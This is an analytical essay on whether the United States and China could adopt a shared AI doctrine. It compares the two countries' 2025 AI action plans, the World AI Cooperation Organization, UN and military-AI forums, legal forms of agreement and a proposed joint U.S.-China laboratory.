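# A joint U.S.-China AI doctrine: whether American innovation incentives and Chinese multilateral diplomacy can be combined, and what stands in the way

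## What a joint doctrine would be

A joint U.S.-China AI doctrine would be a shared statement by the two governments of the principles that guide how each develops and uses artificial intelligence. No such document exists, and the idea is one position in a wider debate over whether the two countries that build the most advanced AI can govern it together. The doctrine would combine American speed and commercial incentives (profit, market access, light regulation) with China's eagerness to build international institutions. Military AI would be the most dangerous area it covers, because a mistake there could start a war.

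Both halves of the doctrine reflect existing policy. The United States has publicly committed to winning the AI race, and the Trump administration has removed its predecessor's rules "in service of speed", in the words of the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a Virginia defence think tank. China responded in July 2025 with a global governance plan and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Some Chinese writing comes close to combining the two approaches. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, argues that safety and innovation must advance together and suggests that the two countries jointly classify AI risks and assess safety.

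Pairing American innovation with Chinese diplomacy is too neat, though, because Washington has also built international AI institutions. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) counts 55 nations that support an American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In September 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier. The proposal would therefore combine the current policies of two governments, and the American policy is quite new.

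The American half of the doctrine, light regulation at home, needs no other country's consent, but the Chinese half, an international institution, is worth little if the United States stays out. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects American hostility to global governance to increase China's influence inside international organisations, though the organisations themselves may matter less as a result. On that view, China's contribution to the bargain loses value for as long as Washington refuses it. American critics still see it as a threat, as the title of Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, shows.

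Military AI is the hardest part because it leaves so little time to respond. If a system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The targeted government might struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Commercial incentives probably help least here, since a general staff has much less to gain from market access than a company does. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. The Center for a New American Security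 (CNAS, 2026) also thinks the two sides could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic constraints on military innovation.

### The technology and the two countries' positions

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Nuclear reactors and many industrial chemicals are dual-use too, but AI is an awkward case because the same model can help a programmer find a flaw in a bank's software and help an attacker exploit it.

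Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. The processing power this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip (a processor built for training and running such models), performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. Training on this scale produces frontier models, the most capable of their time, and it takes large buildings, a great deal of electricity and hardware that few companies can make.

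Each party to an agreement needs a way to verify that the other is keeping it. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a model has learned. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, concluded in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify." Chips and data centres are physical, so he may be wrong about some kinds of agreement, but the burden of proof is on those who think so.

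At the end of 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models, and Chinese companies offer the strongest open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), American firms use advanced chips and fast-growing data centres to build the most capable models, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper open models. The Chinese strategy has worked well enough that its open models account for over a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. The size of the American lead is in dispute. Trump put it at a year or more in September, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported,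 but that is a politician's claim, not a measurement. The best Chinese open models trail by some months. Turbov (2026), of Cambridge's Bennett School, points out that Washington judges progress by computing scale, market value and benchmark results, while Beijing looks at how deeply AI has entered public services and industry.

### What "doctrine" means

In politics, a doctrine is a principle that a government announces and then claims to act on. James Monroe announced one in 1823, when he warned European powers against new colonies in the Americas. Armed forces use the word for the principles that guide how they fight. These principles carry authority, but commanders use their judgement in applying them.

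A joint U.S.-China AI doctrine would be only a set of principles shared by the two governments. In the American military, "joint doctrine" means guidance on how the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services operate together, not with foreign partners. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is responsible for it. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) uses the term in this sense when it discusses the use of force. A defence reader may therefore well take the phrase "joint U.S.-China AI doctrine" to mean a manual for war shared by the two countries' officers.

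Principles are harder to check than quantities. An inspector could count the chips in a building, but could check for "human control" only after both sides had agreed on what it means.

### How much the two sides could agree to

Agreements between rivals come in several depths. In rising order of commitment, with an AI example for each:

- Common vocabulary: both governments adopt one definition of human control over a weapon.
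- Parallel national pledges: each government has its own companies test new models for help with making pathogens, whatever the other does.
- Exchange of information: each government warns the other when one of its AI systems runs out of control.
- Joint institutions: a standing body with staff from both countries tests frontier models.
- Binding limits: both governments accept a legal ban on AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons.

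Vocabulary matters in a joint doctrine. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts in the Straits Times article, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus calls it more technically precise than anything the U.S. government has produced on AI terms, but regrets the lack of a mechanism for bringing its definitions into American standards-setting. The two governments' accounts of the September 2026 summit differ even on the name of the technology. The White House reported an agreement to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according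 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the English text of the Chinese account still says AI.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for parallel pledges backed by an exchange of information. Each country would act on AI risks because its own security requires it, and through regular talks each would learn how much thought the other had given to a danger. Sheehan thinks enforceable binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. If China offered safety work in return for looser American limits on chip sales, Sheehan would leave the negotiations, expecting the work to be half-hearted and therefore useless. This is an argument against a joint doctrine that trades American commercial benefits for Chinese diplomacy. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate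 to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want the official talks to stay a modest exchange of technical practice, with chip controls off the agenda.

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats this exchange of information as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. It has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's innovation. That will disappoint anyone who wants limits on AI, but it is probably also why two competitors could accept it.

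RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) goes much further, calling for a bilateral framework on military AI that constrains both sides equally. It describes this as "SALT for the algorithm age", a reference to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow. *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) argues that cooperation needs nothing so ambitious, because joint research, incident reporting and adversarial testing of models can go ahead without shared laws or aligned regulation. The idea of a joint doctrine leaves open how deep the agreement should go, but its Chinese half implies multilateral institutions, and American officials currently refuse to let such institutions govern AI.

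### Legal forms, and how long they last

The United States can make a promise to another government in three legal forms. They differ a lot in what a president must do to obtain them, but less in how firmly they hold afterwards.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, 67 if all of them attend, and no president's party has held that many seats for decades. Once in force, it binds the country under international and domestic law. Presidents have nonetheless left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Treaties can also expire, as New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, did in February 2026. Perry World House notes that nothing has replaced it.

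An executive agreement binds the country under international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. The president can make one alone or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon took the second route with the SALT interim agreement of 1972. Whether an executive agreement lasts depends on later presidents. Administrations of both parties renewed the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979, most recently in December 2024 with a narrower scope. But after Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second exit on returning to office.

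A political commitment has no legal force, so a president can make one quickly and a successor can drop it just as quickly. The United States under Obama and five other powers concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons is also a political commitment. Such a promise lasts mostly because both sides still want it, and it helps if the work does not depend on one leader's support. China Focus gives the example of climate policy, where cooperation between the two countries depended on presidential support and shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

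The choice is narrower for military AI. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, bars the executive branch from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. A hotline or a glossary would not fall under that rule, but a binding cap on military AI very likely would.

China has the same range of instruments, but its domestic politics are different. Under a 1990 law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, while the State Council, the cabinet, approves lesser ones. The Communist Party's leaders settle the substance beforehand, so agreements seldom run into trouble at home after China signs them. China also makes major commitments without treaties. It has declared since 1964 that it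 will never use nuclear weapons first, and it treats three joint communiqués with Washington, from 1972, 1979 and 1982, as the foundation of the relationship. No change of ruling party threatens these commitments, but China's leaders could reinterpret them, and no domestic court or opposition would be able to object. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong, a registered treaty, as a historical document without practical meaning.

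### Four questions for any agreement

Earlier bargains over dangerous technology are therefore a better guide than legal form to whether a promise between rivals will last. Four questions allow a fair comparison of a nuclear treaty, a hacking pledge and an AI hotline.

What did each side promise? Vague words are easier to sign and easier to evade, as the argument over "human control" shows.

The idea of a joint doctrine rests on the claim that American incentives and Chinese institutions would each give the other country something it lacks. This matters because a government that gains nothing from an agreement has no reason to keep it.

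How did anyone check compliance? The answer may be inspectors, satellites, a company's records or nothing whatever.

An agreement can collapse or survive because of something outside its text, such as an election, a war, a spying scandal or an industry that finds the rules useful.

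## The American and Chinese plans for governing AI

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Three days later, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair that also serves as a diplomatic gathering. These plans are the fullest official statements of what each government would bring to a joint doctrine, though neither was written for that purpose.

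### America's AI Action Plan

The American plan aims for what Trump, quoted at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The rest of the plan is mostly a list of tasks for federal agencies, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces in plain text. The budget office is to find federal rules that slow AI down and get them repealed. Agencies that fund AI should consider how strictly each state regulates it, and may give less to the strict ones. Data centres get faster environmental permits and access to federal land. The Defense Department is to list the work that AI could take over, and to hand each task to AI permanently once its automation succeeds.

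Private companies pay for nearly all of the American plan. It has no budget of its own, since only Congress can appropriate money, so it relies on research grants, the chip-factory subsidies that Congress approved in 2022 and the government's existing export lenders. It also encourages companies by reducing their costs and delays.

The plan contains more on safety than its slogans suggest. The White House concedes that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on making models easier to interpret and control. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, is to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that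 screen orders and check customers. But these are all American measures to protect American security, and CAISI is also to check Chinese models for backdoors and Communist Party talking points.

The White House is hostile to international bodies, but its plan does not call for American diplomats to leave them. The White House complains that efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and elsewhere have too often produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American officials to use their position in those bodies to argue for innovation and against "authoritarian influence". For controls on technology, it prefers agreements among a few allies, rather than depending on treaty bodies with a wide membership.

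### China's Global AI Governance Action Plan

China addressed its plan to other countries. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by the Chinese foreign ministry, treats AI as an international public good, and most of its thirteen points are appeals that begin "we need to" or "we encourage". Beijing wants countries to build power supplies, networks and data centres together, especially in the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). It also wants cross-border open-source communities, shared data sets, and common standards for the energy and water that AI uses. It asks leading AI countries to help developing ones with joint laboratories, training, and platforms on which governments recognise each other's safety assessments.

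One point, on safety, covers sorting AI systems into tiers by risk, tracing AI services to prevent misuse, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. China wants the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

The thirteen points do not specify any agency, deadline or sum of money, and they do not cover military AI. The appeal to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is an implicit complaint about American chip restrictions.

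Comparing the two documents exaggerates the difference between the countries, because the White House wrote its plan to direct its own civil service and Beijing wrote its plan to persuade foreigners. China directs its own officials through other policies, notably the AI Plus initiative, a programme to push AI into every industry. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The American plan contains nothing as directive as these targets.

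The table compares the plans, subject to that caution. Its last column is a judgement about whether one document could contain both positions without contradiction.

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan | One document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Global dominance in AI | AI as a public good that all countries share | No |
| Open models | Support them, so that leading ones carry American values | Build open-source communities across borders | Yes, without the clause on values |
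| Wider use of AI | Trial sites, a "try-first" culture, models for federal staff | Public services go first, then industry, farming and health care | Yes |
| Research on how models work | Fund interpretability and control | Improve interpretability and transparency | Yes |
| Safety tests | Test for cyber and weapons risks, and test Chinese models for backdoors | Risk tiers, a testing system, mutual recognition of assessments | Yes for shared risks, no for tests aimed at the other country |
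| Incidents | Train response teams and share vulnerabilities inside the United States | Share warnings and emergency response across borders | Yes |
| Energy | Build power stations quickly with less environmental review | Set efficiency standards for energy and water | Partly |
| Developing countries | Sell complete American systems to countries in an American alliance | Offer infrastructure, training and joint laboratories | Only as parallel programmes |
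| International bodies | Use them to counter Chinese influence | Make the UN the main channel | No |
| Chips | Tighten export controls and press allies to follow | Remove technology barriers | No |
| Military use | Adopt AI aggressively | Nothing | No Chinese text to combine |
| Who pays | Companies, plus existing federal programmes | Unspecified | Open |

The rows that fit are technical. Interpretability is probably the best of them, since neither government loses anything if the other understands its own models better. But none of them involves exchanging American incentives for Chinese institutions. Each government could do most of the work at home, as it would under Sheehan's parallel pledges. The exception is mutual recognition of safety tests, which would require American officials to trust Chinese laboratories' results while CAISI searches Chinese models for backdoors.

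### Who supplies the incentives

China already subsidizes its chip and AI companies, so it has little need for American innovation incentives. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies. During the 2025 conference, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for firms to buy compute. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, and its core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan.

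Chinese laboratories also have an incentive to give models away. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, explains the logic in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. American laboratories charge high prices for closed models, while Chinese ones release the weights and hope to become the default in countries where price matters more than a small advantage on benchmarks. But nobody can charge much for something that anyone can download, and García Herrero describes a sector with world-class engineering and almost no visible profit from the models themselves.

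That may limit how long the releases continue. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of five specialists on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says companies might stop because training costs keep rising and more powerful open models are riskier to release. She thinks Xi's speech to the conference suggested that Beijing isn't ready to give up open models yet, because their popularity is a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

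The United States also conducts a lot of diplomacy, much of it to sell American technology. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for particular countries, which include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as farming or health care. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and the State Department coordinates the government's help, which can include loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies. The administration reasons on its *AI Action Plan* website that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards.

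Washington has since extended this approach. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that coordinate their supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps whose volunteers would help partner countries adopt American AI.

Both governments subsidise their industries and court other countries, so the premise that America would bring the incentives and China the diplomacy is mostly wrong. They differ over who may join. Washington offers a commercial package to countries willing to enter its alliance, while Beijing offers membership of an organisation to any state that wants it. This difference matters for the bargain because China's most obvious shortage is of advanced chips, which Washington does not want to put into a multilateral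 framework.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new body at the 2025 conference (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. According to the article-by-article review by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the organisation is to match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, help members build their own capacity, align their rules and technical standards, and promote open-source work. It may deal only with civilian AI.

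It has two organs, a secretariat and a council. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so on paper China could be outvoted. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that with three members, two would make a quorum and the supposedly global organisation would amount to a bilateral arrangement.

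It is unclear whether that threshold has been reached. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on a Russian business site, gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian government's decree approving it, and may have confused the two.

Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's mail agency, which sorts countries into ten classes and has another for the poorest. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects, if the council approves. Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS (the bloc that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China), finds the financial rules thin in the column *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"). Sytnik says they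 set no ceiling on one donor's share, require no public register of contributions and include no procedure for conflicts of interest.

The WAICO agreement has little on compliance. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration, and there is no permanent body of independent experts. That is reasonable for an organisation that runs training courses, but if members adopted a limit on AI, WAICO could not check whether they were complying with it.

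More states have signed since the original signing, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August the Chinese foreign minister counted 38 founders, among them Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* observes that no G7 or EU country took part in the original signing, and Sytnik found none among the 38. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have joined, but India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have not. India's absence probably hurts the organization most, because India also wants to speak for the Global South.

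Kazakhstan may be the best test of whether the two systems can coexist. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July, which WAICO's rules allow. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries that also join a competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. If the State Department adopted the warning, it would shrink the middle ground that a joint doctrine would need.

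At the 2026 conference, Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Thirty countries will get access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, Fortune (2026) reported. The same day, China's planning commission and other departments issued a follow-up plan for international cooperation, which, unlike the 2025 text, is backed by ministries. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power, open source and training among the plan's eight areas.

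### A public good or a bid for influence

China describes all this as a public good, and the claim has some merit. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and little prospect of one. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, thinks their leaders will take an offer of protection from exclusion more seriously than critics in Washington suppose. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the Shanghai conference and, according to Xinhua, said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern the technology. American policy has also been erratic. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS argues that China may look like the more predictable partner, citing a short-lived U.S. requirement for export licences before foreigners could use Anthropic's models.

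The programme is small, however, with five thousand places over five years, or about seven a year for each of the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN. Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries.

A less charitable reading is that China is seeking influence and markets. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that Beijing uses "true multilateralism" to mean parallel institutions under its own leadership. An organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards slowly shapes what governments regard as normal, and its members carry those habits into more powerful forums. Caster worries particularly about cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state controls the internet and information within its borders, which leaves little room for international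 human rights law. China's 2025 plan mentions national sovereignty twice and never mentions human rights.

Schaefer describes WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI technology, but notes that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies to govern technology have not been very successful. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through official documents.

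Both readings can be true. A storm warning is useful no matter who sends it, and a weather service that depends on Chinese software is likely to buy more of it. America's export programme has the same mixed motives, though America doesn't claim that it serves everyone. Seeing who pays for WAICO's projects and which companies win the contracts would help show how much of its work is generosity, but outsiders may never find out without a public register of donors.

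Sytnik also raises the possibility that Beijing could end up using the organisation as a bargaining chip with Washington. This is perhaps the most realistic way WAICO could feature in a joint doctrine, though the other founders would have good reason to resent it.

### The United Nations, from paired resolutions to a split vote

In 2024 the two countries came close to a joint doctrine on paper. On 21 March the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that stressed human rights (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). China was among its 123 co-sponsors (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024).

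On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, again by consensus. Most sponsors of the 25 June draft (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, 2024) were developing countries such as Algeria, Cuba and Pakistan, and the United States was not among them. By adoption the resolution had more than 140 sponsors, Fortune (2024) reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American and Chinese resolutions complementary, describing the American one as more general and the Chinese one as focused on capacity, and thanked Washington for its positive role.

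Neither resolution was binding or provided for anyone to check what governments did about it. Each country gained some prestige and gave up almost nothing. The arrangement depended on an American administration that wanted to lead at the UN, and voters replaced that administration four months later.

In August 2025 the Assembly agreed without a vote on the terms of two new institutions, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence, but have no power to prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved their appointments by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

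At an AI summit in New Delhi that month, Kratsios stated the American position: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States signed the summit's non-binding declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The Trump administration had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. It will evidently accept joint declarations in some cases, and objects mainly to an international body with a continuing role, which is what China most wants.

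The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Iran proposed a regional AI academy, an investment fund and a digital free zone there, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Magliveras doubts that the UN's efforts can produce binding law, and suggests that WAICO's rules might become a foundation if the scientific panel ever had to draft rules. That is a long way off, since the panel has no mandate to draft anything, but it shows why Washington might care about rules written in Shanghai by an organisation it does not intend to join.

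### Military AI in multilateral forums

Military AI falls outside almost everything described so far. WAICO is restricted to civilian uses, and the General Assembly put the same limit on its panel and dialogue. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere, and the two countries' roles in those discussions are less clear-cut.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states endorsed a short call to action, including the United States and China. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, and both the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans,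 described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its rivals do not.

The United States also launched its own political declaration on responsible military AI, described by Camp and Bachman, at the Hague summit. The 2023 journal note *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued that AI could help commanders avoid unintended engagements and reduce civilian casualties. China has not endorsed the declaration, and apparently finds American-led principles as unattractive as the United States finds a Shanghai headquarters.

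Binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, are left to talks in Geneva. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed these weapons there for 13 years. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement.

Both countries' positions on autonomous weapons leave them a lot of freedom. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each strike. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It described such weapons narrowly, as ones that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning beyond what people expect. A weapon with an off switch would arguably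 fall outside that description, and commanders want weapons they can switch off. In December 2025 the United States voted against the General Assembly's yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained.

On 21 November 2026 the parties in Geneva nonetheless agreed to start drafting international rules. Government experts have two years to produce a text, The Science Diplomat reported, but whether it will be binding is undecided. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision matters for a joint doctrine because American and Chinese officials will have to negotiate together by a deadline and define human control in enough detail to distinguish one weapon from another. They could easily agree on a definition that exempts everything either side is building.

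### Britain's Manchester Compact

A British proposal is the newest possible common ground between the American and Chinese plans. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

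The G20 has advantages as a venue because both countries are members and neither controls it. It works through communiqués and has no headquarters or inspectors, so a compact there would be a joint statement of the kind the Trump administration has sometimes accepted. Two of the four subjects already have some support in Washington and Beijing. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must always be under human control, and the incident channel agreed in September would handle some of the disclosure.

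Human oversight will still take some negotiating. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in the DigiChina forum that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's speech contained the first explicit reference to losing control of AI that Arcesati knows of. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, thinks the new emphasis on safety suggests that Beijing takes the risk more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Lu also thinks safety may be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests overlap.

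Independent checks are the hardest item on Burnham's list to agree on. Washington rejects international oversight, and China's 2025 plan offers mutual recognition of safety assessments, under which each government would trust the other's tests without inspecting anything. Both governments could probably sign a compact limited to the other three items, but nobody would check whether either one complied.

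## Published proposals, from shared safety tests to a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would combine the two countries' AI efforts more fully than any other published proposal. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that both governments should back a single AI laboratory and keep it the best in the world. Most other experts propose far less, typically an exchange of testing methods or a way to report accidents.

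### The joint laboratory

The laboratory would begin as a merger of one leading company from each country. Goldstein and Salib's example is a merger of OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, which they call OpenSeek. It would pay the highest salaries in the field, and both governments would put their AI investment into it until it had the world's largest stock of compute. Its staff would train one base model, then adapt it to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the processing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's compute could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of the model. Their earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), also proposes American and Chinese co-chief executives, with equal control of the company and an equal share of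 its profits for each government.

Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory would end the race by giving both countries the best model at the same time. They fear that a country falling behind in a contest for decisive military technology may attack before its rival pulls away, and equal access would remove that reason to attack. Disarmament would remove it too, but giving up frontier models, unlike giving up missiles, would also mean giving up the medicine and economic growth those models might bring. Promising to share models might be easier because software costs almost nothing to copy, but either country could hide its best model and hand over a worse one. A joint laboratory avoids this problem as long as neither country has a better model elsewhere. It would also reduce the temptation to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

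The plan is a lopsided version of the joint doctrine. It includes a shared institution and shared profits, but state investment would replace much of the competition between companies that drives American AI, and other countries would have no say.

Goldstein and Salib compare the race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off. Critics may object that AI has no finishing line, and that a lead's value could grow faster than its size, so that a 10 per cent advantage might be worth four times as much as a 5 per cent one. Goldstein and Salib reply that the first small gains would then be worth the least, so level rivals have the weakest reason to race. That is a good answer for level rivals, but by the same reasoning a country with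 a comfortable lead should race harder, and Trump says the United States has one. Companies are also starting to use their best models to train the next ones. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) believe that the first company to master this could become impossible to catch, which would make a lead even more valuable.

Either country might also build a better model in secret. Goldstein and Salib answer that the most powerful systems need large, conspicuous industrial facilities, and that the two governments would need to be open only about their very best models. They cite New START, whose inspections helped Washington and Moscow reduce their arsenals, but concede that its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Open competition may be a harder problem than secrecy. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies outside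 the merger would keep building models, and the laboratory would have to beat all of them every year. The plan relies on government money to keep the laboratory ahead, which seems optimistic because two chief executives and two governments would be in charge of it.

American critics would see the laboratory as a gift of technology to China, and they have some historical support. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. Goldstein and Salib accept this outcome because they see leaks as an advantage when rivals need to advance together, but an official who wants to keep the American lead has no reason to agree.

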